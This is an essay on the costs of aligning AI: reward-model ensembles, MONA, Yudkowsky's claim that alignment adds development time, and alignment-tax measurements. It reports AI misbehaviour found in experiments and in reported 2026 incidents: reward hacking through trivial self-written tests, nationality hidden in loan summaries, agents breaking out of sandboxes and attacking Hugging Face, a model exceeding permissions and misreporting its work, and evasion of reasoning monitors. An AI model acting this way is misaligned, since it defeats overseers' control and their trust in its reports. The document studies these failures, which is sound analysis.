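Developers can apply the same caution to the reward instead. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They combined the models' scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the models.

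Suppose four models give one answer 3 points and a fifth gives it 9, while all five give another answer 4 points. The first answer has the higher mean, 4.2, but only because of the fifth model's score, which is probably a mistake. The second answer wins under both cautious methods, because the first answer's lowest score is 3 and its mean minus half the variance is about 1.3, while the second answer scores 4 on each measure.

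Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models, using a reward model with 7 billion weights as the gold standard. In some runs they added noise to the data by reversing a quarter of the preferences, since human judges disagree about that often. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious method over-optimised, but averaging the reward models' scores did when the data was noisy. All three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean data and up to about 75% with noisy data.

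In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this took a weight of 0.2, which made the final result significantly worse. This is good evidence that an ensemble can greatly reduce the KL penalty needed, at least for small models and when another network stands in for human judgement.

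An ensemble only detects errors on which its members disagree. Since the five models learned from the same comparisons, they could all overrate long answers without disagreeing. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses fewer computing resources by giving a single network three separate outputs, and reports gold scores similar to those of three full models. However, sharing so much of the network may make shared errors more likely. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of any answer that is unlike the model's typical ones. This doesn't require disagreement, but it penalises unusually good answers as well as unusually deceptive ones.

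### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") limits how long after an action rewards still count towards it, whereas the other methods limit how far a system moves from familiar behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it, so training can reinforce a first step whose only purpose is to make cheating possible later. In MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be. The system can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer thinks each step is a good idea.

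In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests, which another model scored for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times and used the same rewards for both, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program also reinforced the writing of the tests.

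The researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting artificial. In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

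The overseer has to base approval on predicted outcomes rather than observed ones. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing the expected answers into a program. Developers therefore have to keep steps small enough to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

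### What a limit costs

A limit doesn't make a system less useful if it removes only errors, but it can also remove good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it.

The size of the loss depends on the proxy. If the proxy is perfect and the true values of the options are standard normal, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 achieves 2.7 on average, while the best of a million options is worth 4.9. Changing q to 0.001 raises the average to 3.4 and makes the ceiling on harm ten times as high. The developer sees the improvement immediately but may not see the extra risk until something goes wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk,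 until (possibly sudden) failure". A competitor who removes the limit gets the whole improvement, so this loss is part of the alignment tax, meaning the time, money or performance that developers give up to make a system aligned.

Recent experiments give a rough idea of how much performance these limits can sacrifice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Choosing among 75 candidate actions, with some randomness to guard against overrated ones, raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points at the better settings. Making the choice much more random lost most of the gain, so in this test too much caution made the robots less safe as well as less useful.

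In MONA's programming experiment, removing the limit raised the score but made the programs worse. Neither experiment measures how much a company that uses a limit would lose to a rival that doesn't. That depends partly on how customers judge the products. If they rely on benchmarks that resemble the developer's proxy, they may choose the unlimited system even though it is worse. They would probably notice programs that don't work and switch back. They are much less likely to notice a small increase in the chance of a disaster, so competition pushes companies hardest to drop the limits that guard against rare harms.

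## Why an aligned system may take longer to build than an unaligned one

Limiting how hard a system optimises takes time, because the developer has to design the limit, test it and work within it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that such precautions add up to a long delay. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason in most fields about as well as people can.) He was writing for people who already accepted that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, but doubted that giving it a good one would take much longer.

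His argument is about serial time, which is calendar time that a project cannot shorten by adding people, because each step waits for the last. On the website Arbital, he put it as a proposition that readers could vote on. It compares two projects:

- The careful project builds an aligned advanced AI. It hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%.
- The corner-cutting project builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do, and takes every possible short cut.

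The comparison is between a careful project and one that cuts corners, with the same knowledge of how to make AI capable and similar computing power. The proposition is that the careful project ordinarily needs at least 50% more serial time than the other, or two years more, whichever is less.

The proposition is about the schedule of a single project and doesn't address how fast alignment research advances as a field. It also sets a low standard of care, since a project with a 26% chance of success counts as careful. A project that wanted a 90% chance would presumably need longer. However, the careful project does not have to match its rival's product, and building a system only powerful enough for some limited task may save work.

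### How much of a lead a careful project needs

A careful project needs at least 50% more time than one that cuts corners, or at least two more years if the corner-cutting project takes longer than four years.

| Corner-cutting project | Careful project, at least | Extra time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 6 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 3 years | 1 year | 50% |
| 4 years | 6 years | 2 years | 50% |
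| 6 years | 8 years | 2 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 12 years | 2 years | 20% |

The proposition is therefore a stronger claim about short projects than about long ones, since few managers would be surprised if a ten-year project took 20% longer.

If everyone works at the same pace, a careful project finishes first only if its head start is at least as long as the extra time alignment takes. It needs a one-year lead over a rival that is two years from finishing, and a two-year lead over a rival that is four or more years away. Without a head start, it would have to work one and a half times as fast as any rival that needs up to four years to finish.

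A project can also lose its lead. Suppose it is 18 months ahead and its precautions take a year, which leaves six months to spare. If rivals steal or copy nine months' worth of its work, it will finish three months behind them. An introduction to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list by Nate Soares of MIRI, therefore calls for a safety-conscious group with "more than a year of lead time" and enough security to keep it. By Yudkowsky's rule, a one-year lead is enough only if cutting corners would produce the system in two years or less.

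MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), predicted that aligning most kinds of AGI retroactively would require "long, multi-year delays". On that view, a six-month lead would not be enough for a company that left its precautions until the final year. MIRI wanted developers to start with methods they could understand, even though this might also slow them down.

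### Where the extra time goes

Yudkowsky expects a careful project to need components that its rival can do without, such as tools for monitoring the system. It might also need a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. One team can build a monitoring tool while others work on the rest of the system, so it may add a lot of effort but little time. Properties that must hold throughout the system, such as never using more resources than a task requires, are more likely to cause delays because any later change could break them.

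A team building an aligned system also has to inspect its work more closely. It has to check that any new optimisation method will not do something dangerous. When the system does something unexpected, the team stops to find out why, while a less careful team tries patches until the system seems to run. Testing also takes longer, because the careful team has to test individual functions and larger components as well as the whole system.

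Some designs require a person to approve every major step, which limits how fast the work can go. Suppose a project involves 200 important decisions and each waits two days for approval. The approvals add 400 days if every decision depends on the one before, or 40 days if reviewers can consider ten at a time.

Finally, the careful project has to reject some faster designs. It cannot let the AI rewrite large parts of itself, so its programmers have to do work that the rival's system does on its own. Yudkowsky also thought a careful team might avoid rented cloud computers, and might avoid large neural networks wherever people needed to understand each step. Leading developers now build their systems mainly from large neural networks, so following the last restriction would mean almost starting again.

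How much this extra work delays a project depends on how well the project can divide it up. The manual for COCOMO II, a model for estimating the cost of software, gives an example of a project that needs 50 person-months of effort but takes 11 months (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000). A common rule of thumb is that calendar time grows with the cube root of effort, so 50% more effort adds only about 14% to the schedule, and a project that takes 50% longer needs about 3.4 times the effort. Evidence that safety raises a product's cost by half therefore doesn't show that it lengthens the schedule by half.

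Yudkowsky expects a large total mainly because the team does not know in advance which part will fail. Engineers could have saved the space shuttle Challenger by strengthening the rubber seals in its boosters, but a team that doesn't know the seals are the problem has to strengthen everything. He compares this to Roman bridges, some of which have stood for two thousand years because their builders made them far stronger than necessary.

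Yudkowsky also argues that people underestimate unfamiliar work. He recalls an experiment in which students gave almost the same forecasts for the best case and the average case, and usually did slightly worse than their worst-case forecast. Early AI researchers similarly underestimated computer vision, which they assigned to undergraduates as a summer project. But computer vision was a capability problem, so capability research can overrun too. If a team expects to spend 12 months on capability and 3 on alignment, and both take twice as long as planned, alignment still adds 25% to the capability time. The proposition requires alignment to overrun by a larger percentage than capability. Yudkowsky expects this because general intelligence might solve narrow problems like vision without extra work, but would not supply good goals.

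### Soares's list of things that could go wrong

In July 2017, Soares described an imaginary company, DeepAI, whose system is good at general learning but not yet dangerous. If DeepAI were reckless, it could have the system improving itself within a year. Soares listed 17 kinds of discovery that could force the company to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system instead.

Many of the difficulties in building an aligned system come from adding safety features to a system that nobody designed for them. For example, the programmers might want an alarm that sounds when the system thinks about something forbidden, but its thoughts are spread across so many parts that no program can recognise them. If they forbid it to think about deceiving people, it might no longer be able to ask them clear questions. If they want it to consult people about difficult choices, it might ask far too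 many questions or far too few.

Other problems appear only as the system grows. Parts that were in balance fall out of balance, and one takes over. The system may also be easy to trick or blackmail, which matters if the company plans to use it among hostile people. Soares expected that fixing this could take many months.

Soares also warned against treating only the symptoms, since that can silence a team's alarms without making the system safer. Fixing the cause takes longer, especially in a large system. He compared this with adding a feature to Twitter, which is far harder than adding it to a Twitter clone written in an afternoon.

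Many unlikely problems can add up to a substantial delay. Suppose each of the 17 problems has a 10% chance of occurring and would take four months to fix. The average delay is then 6.8 months, slightly more than the six months that Yudkowsky's rule requires on a one-year path. If the problems are independent, there is an 83% chance of at least one. But many of them share a cause, the system's opacity, so they would probably occur together, and the company might face either very little delay or a delay of years. The 10% and the four months are invented for illustration, and Soares gave no probabilities.

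Some of the list now looks dated. He imagined a system that its operators could direct only by designing rewards, but developers can now give a language model a task in ordinary words. The problem of people tricking a system remains, since users still find ways to make language models break their rules.

Soares later called the list "narrow and obviously generated by one person" and worried that readers would take it for a survey of the main obstacles. He thought the real difficulty would come earlier and be more embarrassing. Developers would have a large collection of numbers and a few crude tools for looking inside. They would see the system planning to kill everyone, and nobody would know how to change it. Training against the tools might only teach the system to hide the plan. A manager can at least guess how long it would take to fix the 17 problems on the list, but if nobody knows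 how to fix the system, the delay has no obvious limit.

### Space probes, secure software and power stations

Yudkowsky also argues by comparison with other projects. He lists six requirements that he says usually add at least 50% to development time, including safety, working the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, and avoiding even one catastrophic failure. He says all six apply to AI alignment. His examples include space probes, nearly bug-free NASA software, the secure operating system OpenBSD, cryptography and nuclear power stations. He presents these examples as what he believes to be normal, and gives no measurements for most of them.

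NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) compares the costs of two space probe missions. Mars Pathfinder, which landed successfully in 1997, cost about $200 million to develop. Mars '98, which combined an orbiter with a lander and carried about three times as much science, cost about $190 million. NASA lost both Mars '98 spacecraft in 1999. The reviewers concluded that Mars '98 was underfunded by at least 30%. An adequate budget would therefore have been at least 30% or 43% larger, depending on whether the shortfall is a share of the actual or the required budget.

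Both losses fit Soares's observation that the worst software faults in space usually come from a normally reliable component that produces wrong but plausible output. The orbiter's contractor supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric. The lander probably shut off its engines too early because a sensor registered the unfolding of its legs as a landing. Engineers had tested the lander with its sensors wired incorrectly and did not repeat the test with the right wiring.

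These figures are about money, and Mars missions have unusual schedules. Launch opportunities last about a month and come about 26 months apart. A team that misses one because it needs another fortnight of testing has to wait more than two years. That is longer than Yudkowsky's maximum, but nearly all of the delay is spent waiting for the planets to return to suitable positions. Deep Space 1, a mission to test new technology, had a more flexible launch date. NASA delayed it by several months and reduced its objectives, and it succeeded. Deep Space 1 is the closer comparison because an AI developer can also start another training run when it is ready.

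NASA's software seems to support the proposition more strongly. Yudkowsky reports that some projects spent 100 times the usual amount per line to make their code almost free of bugs. By the cube-root rule, a project with 100 times the effort takes about 4.6 times as long. The increase is much smaller for ordinary software. According to Softstar Systems' *SystemStar Guided Tour*, which describes a program based on COCOMO, software with very low required reliability takes 82% of the effort of software with normal reliability. Moving from very low to normal reliability therefore takes about 22% more effort, or about 7% more time by the same rule. Normal reliability is far below what a spacecraft needs, so the two figures suggest that the extra time needed for safety depends mainly on how much safety a project requires.

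The other examples are harder to apply to AI. Yudkowsky guesses that OpenBSD took more than 50% longer per feature because its developers kept the code small and reviewed all of it, but nobody can review a model with billions of weights in the same way. Cryptography may be a better match for the adversarial part of alignment. Professional cryptographers don't trust a code just because they cannot break it themselves. They wait for other people to try, which takes calendar time. Comparing a nuclear power station with a coal one does not separate the time spent on safety from the time spent building a different machine. It would be better to compare a carefully built reactor with a carelessly built one.

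### Whether AI is like other engineering

*Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, an essay by a physicist who worked alongside builders of missile guidance systems and solar probes, notes that those engineers knew exactly what each component had to do. For example, a component might have to take a measurement at fixed intervals with no more than a certain amount of noise. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody knew how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Much of the value of a very capable AI would come from similar inventions, so its makers cannot list the right actions in advance.

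The physicist still thinks AI needs something like this kind of engineering. A solar probe's sensor has to work the first time it enters the sun's outer atmosphere, and AIs have to behave well the first time they get a chance to seize power permanently. The specification might have to describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, but the essay admits that nobody knows how to write or test such a specification.

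One critic suggested a more modest aim, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The physicist replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another possible objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can learn from each version. The essay compares this to testing a bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth of the power, then two tenths, do not make the full-sized explosion safe.

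The analogy depends on the danger appearing suddenly, as it did with some of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's agents. If early versions show the same faults in milder forms, gradual testing works much better. Unlike the builders of probes, AI developers can usually withdraw a faulty model and retrain it. An extra 50% for safety may be too high an estimate for failures that developers can undo, but far too low for those they can neither undo nor reproduce in a test.

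### Whether alignment is part of making AI useful

A common objection is that customers will not pay for an AI that ignores what they want. Developers train language models on human preferences partly to make them useful, and this training also removes much bad behaviour. A commenter on the essay about high-reliability engineering noted that much of AI companies' safety work is writing long descriptions of how a model should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice or help with a bioweapon. These descriptions grow longer as models become more capable. A company that skipped the training and the descriptions would have a worse product.

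Both projects have to do some of the same alignment work, so counting all alignment work as delay exaggerates the difference between their schedules. Suppose the corner-cutting project takes two years, including six months spent teaching its model to follow instructions. The careful project needs those six months too. It would take 50% longer only if it needed another 12 months of serial work that the corner-cutting project can skip.

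But developers who want a useful system are under pressure to fix only the faults that customers notice, and customers are unlikely to notice a small risk of disaster. Yudkowsky also distinguishes real alignment from using rewards to train a system to obey orders. The project that cuts corners in the proposition may not need customers, since a superintelligence could be worth building for its owner's use alone. How much extra work alignment takes therefore depends on how many of the dangerous faults also make a system less useful in everyday work.

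A more ambitious version of the objection is that one method might make AI both more capable and better aligned. For example, a tool that explains a network's mistakes could help a developer improve the network's performance and find hidden goals. Such a method would shorten both schedules but not necessarily close the gap between them. Under the proposition, both projects have the same ideas about capability, so the corner-cutting project can use the method too and then skip the search for hidden goals. The gap disappears only if using the method to improve performance leaves almost no alignment work to do.

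### Whether care saves time

Yudkowsky asked what experienced software manager would believe that building a safe, partly superhuman AI takes only one and a half times as long as building one by cutting every corner. Research on software gives managers some reason to think it takes less time than that. McConnell, in *Software Quality at Top Speed*, reports IBM's finding in the 1970s that the products with the fewest defects had the shortest schedules. The relationship holds until developers remove about 95% of defects before release, and most organisations remove fewer than that. Jones, in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, claims that good methods can remove more than 99% while reducing costs and shortening schedules, though he sells a tool for measuring software quality.

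The explanation is that a fault found late forces people to repeat work. Boehm and Basili, in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, found that less avoidable rework accounted for most of the effort saved by better processes, better architecture and better risk management. COCOMO II puts numbers on several of these factors. For software of two sizes, its published values imply the following differences in effort:

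| Difference between projects | Extra effort for 100,000 lines | Extra effort for a million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Strict requirements instead of general goals | 26% | 42% |
| Resolving few of the main risks early instead of all of them | 38% | 63% |
| The least mature way of working instead of the most mature | 43% | 71% |

Strict requirements add effort, as Yudkowsky would expect, but neglecting risks adds more. A 100,000-line project that has strict requirements and resolves its risks early needs about 9% less effort than an otherwise identical project that has general goals and neglects its risks.

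This is good evidence that not every precaution slows a project down, but weaker evidence about the precautions that alignment requires. The studies cover ordinary software, whose makers have to fix most serious faults eventually because the faults stop it from working. The corner-cutting project can leave a fault unfixed if it harms only other people. The savings also come from catching most faults, while one missed fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Mars orbiter failed because of a single mistake about units. In a program with 10,000 defects, removing 95% leaves 500, and removing 99% leaves 100.

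### When cutting corners produces nothing

A corner-cutting project may also fail completely. McConnell cites a survey by Jones of about 4,000 software projects, in which poor quality contributed to nearly half of all cancellations. NASA saved money on Mars '98, but the project returned no science from Mars. If careless AI projects fail as often, a careful one may finish first even if it is planned to take longer. Suppose a careful attempt takes three years and always works, while a careless one takes two years and works half the time. A careless team that starts again after every failure would need four years on average to succeed.

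That reasoning works for a team deciding how to run its own project, but it is less reassuring when there are many rivals, because only one of them has to succeed. If five careless teams each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding within two years, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. The careful team would still need a lead of about a year to be confident of finishing first.

The failures also differ in kind, because a probe that crashes is useless to its builders, while an unaligned AI may do everything its builders test it for. In the proposition, the project that cuts corners succeeds by its own standard, since it builds a superintelligence. Its mistakes would help the careful project only if they stopped it from building a powerful system. That would happen if capable systems had to be well aligned to work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence against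 this. They were capable enough to break into a real company while doing something their developer did not want.

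## How much time and capability safety work has cost so far

Nobody has run a careful AI project alongside an otherwise identical careless one, so there is no direct test of Yudkowsky's proposition that alignment usually adds at least 50% to the schedule. But researchers have measured how much performance models lose when developers make them safer, and in 2026 leading companies announced several pauses in training. Both give some idea of how much capability or time is lost to safety work on today's systems.

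### Losses in test scores

Researchers usually measure the loss of performance by testing a model twice. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this definition:

alignment tax = score on general tests before safety training − score after it

A model that scores 80 before safety training and 76 after it has a tax of 4 points. If it scores 82 after, the tax is −2 points, because safety training has improved the model. Lower performance can also mean lost time. If rivals' scores rise by 2 points a month, a tax of 4 points leaves a developer two months behind.

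The measured alignment tax depends heavily on the choice of test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained further with human demonstrations and a reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the tax was strongly negative. But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks, though mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training recovered much of the loss. For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

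InstructGPT supports the objection that alignment is part of what makes a model useful, because the people comparing answers mostly wanted a model that followed instructions. It is much weaker evidence about faults that those people would not have noticed.

Safety training seems to reduce capability more clearly in models trained to reason at length. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models trained first to reason and then to refuse harmful requests. The reasoning training made the models better at hard problems but less safe. The safety training restored much of the lost safety but reduced accuracy across three reasoning benchmarks. Of the two safety datasets compared, DirectRefusal improved safety more but also reduced accuracy more.

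The other set, SafeChain, contains answers written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The researchers suspected that such examples would do less damage to a model that already writes similarly. But when they tried SafeChain on a DeepSeek model, it also reduced harmful answers by less than it did in other models.

These results apply when safety training comes last. Reasoning training can damage safety, so a developer who keeps improving a model's reasoning may have to repeat the safety training each time. This repetition could affect the schedule more than the loss of a few points.

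Several groups have tried to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) teaches a model to reason about safety, picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and rewards answers that a program can check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) moves some of the alignment work into pretraining by adding synthetic text to the data. This appears to affect general ability only marginally, and it needs no new training algorithm. The researchers point out that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and barely reduces performance.

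Newer models can also improve in capability and alignment at once. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that its September 2026 model is both its most capable and its best aligned. In the company's test on difficult or impossible tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. A developer's own test is therefore not enough to show that alignment has improved along with capability.

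The evidence so far doesn't support a fixed figure for how much safety work delays development or reduces capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such measurements, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

A low alignment tax may also be a bad sign. The same survey discusses the shallow alignment hypothesis, that some safety training changes how a model responds, such as whether it refuses, more than what it knows or how it reasons. Evidence from some models fits this hypothesis but does not show that safety training never makes deeper changes. Training that teaches a model only when to refuse should hardly lower its scores, but it should also hardly change any unwanted goals.

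### The cost of finding and checking faults

The difference between two test scores leaves out the work of finding what needs fixing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much training it takes to correct failures in models with up to 72 billion weights. The researchers published their measurement plans in advance. For models with 3 billion weights or more, evaluation took between 45% and 71% of the computing time.

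Even these figures exclude the search for failures, because the researchers started with failures they already knew about. They say that the full effort of securing a model includes discovery, correction and validation. They also warn that audits may detect a smaller share of failures as models become more capable, which would make discovery harder as it becomes more important.

In July 2026, OpenAI had trouble finding a model's faults through testing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work on hard problems for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted, and employees who used it found new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved the model's alignment and then restored limited access. If some faults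 appear only after long use, hiring more testers will help find them faster only up to a point.

Some safety work keeps using computing power after training resumes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing as the model runs it monitors. If a developer had a fixed number of chips and monitored everything, the same work would take about 20% longer. A developer that can buy more chips can avoid most of that delay, so monitoring may add much more to its budget than to its schedule.

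Investigating a failure also uses computing. Experts estimated that OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This estimate excludes the research OpenAI delayed in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that GPT-6 Astra's safety checks may also slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to computer security. A benchmark run without those checks would not measure this disruption.

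### Delays and pauses

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. Some of that work also made GPT-4 more useful, so not all of the six months was a delay for safety.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some OpenAI testers had only days for checks that had previously taken months. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reported accusations that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards to release models faster (*Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας*, 2025). OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests, though it still used human ones. Shorter testing is more efficient if the automated tests find the same faults, but we can't tell from the length of testing whether they do.

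Judging the size of a delay requires knowing how long the whole project took. OpenAI doesn't publish this, so the table uses the time between releases instead. GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven version numbers and 392 days later, on 3 September 2026, which is an average of 56 days per version. The table uses this average for OpenAI's 2026 delays and the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 for the GPT-4 delay.

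| Date | Delay or change | Main reason | Length | Share of release interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI tests and adjusts GPT-4 | Alignment, misuse and usefulness | About 6 months | 18% |
| April 2025 | Reports that OpenAI has shortened testing | Competition | Time saved, amount unknown | Unknown |
| July 2026 | OpenAI pauses internal access to a long-running model | Alignment | Unknown | Unknown |
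| July to August 2026 | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mainly security, some alignment | 14 days | 25% |
| July to 28 August 2026 | OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run | Security and alignment | Up to 39 days | Up to 70% |
| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Security and alignment | Several weeks | Unknown |
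| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Mainly security | 11 days | 20% |
| 28 September to 17 November 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra and moves on to GPT-6.2 Astra | Alignment | 17 to 47 days past the planned date | 30% to 84% |

If alignment adds 50% to a schedule, it makes up a third of the total, so 33% is the figure to compare with the last column. But most of these shares are probably too high, because companies work on several models at once and each takes longer than 56 days. For example, OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the attack on Hugging Face, about two months later, happened during that training. That one stage of development had therefore already lasted longer than the average gap between releases.

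The July and August delays overlapped, so adding them together would count some days twice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. The 39-day figure assumes that the hold on the largest run began that day, the earliest likely date.

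OpenAI used the two-week pause to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. For the largest run, it also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. Separately, on 7 August, it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

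Anthropic at first seemed to be avoiding a similar delay. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external tests of hacking ability.

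OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days in September after an agent in training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some of these flaws let agents reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

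Security and alignment are hard to separate in these cases. Protecting GPT-6 Astra from misuse by criminals is security work, not alignment. But OpenAI also has to contain its agents securely because it cannot rely on them to stay within their limits, and Yudkowsky's careful project would need monitoring for the same reason. If the table counted only work that changes what a model tries to do, most of the 2026 delays would shrink or disappear.

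The result depends even more on the period chosen. The two pauses with published lengths total 25 days, and both fell in the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Without them, the paused training would have taken 48 days, so they made it 52% longer, which is very close to Yudkowsky's figure. But over the 467 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the same 25 days added only about 6%.

The pauses also did not clearly delay a release. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* puts Astra's launch a little under two months after GPT-5.6 Sol's, which is about the usual gap. The model might have been ready sooner without the pauses, or OpenAI might have used the pauses for other necessary work. In a separate account of its research, OpenAI says the August pause did not halt everything.

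### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest delay caused by alignment problems came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. OpenAI said Astra was not the model involved in the September internet incident.

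Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" for safety and alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, but a model that keeps going may also be more likely to ignore a limit that blocks its task. OpenAI had the same problem with its long-running model in July.

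OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 50 days after the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore came 17 to 47 days after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had intended. It also came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, about a third longer than the average gap.

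The delay did not obviously make the product worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. But measuring the alignment tax would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra, which customers never received.

It is less clear how much better aligned the new model was. According to the system card, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so the extra weeks may have reduced that problem without removing it.

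GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading while the challenge grows. His worry is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

### Why the record cannot settle the claim

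Nobody has built either of the systems that the proposition compares. The time and capability lost to safety work could rise steeply as systems gain abilities that are harder to test, or fall if AI systems take over more of that work. We can't tell which by extrapolating from a few pauses at one or two companies.

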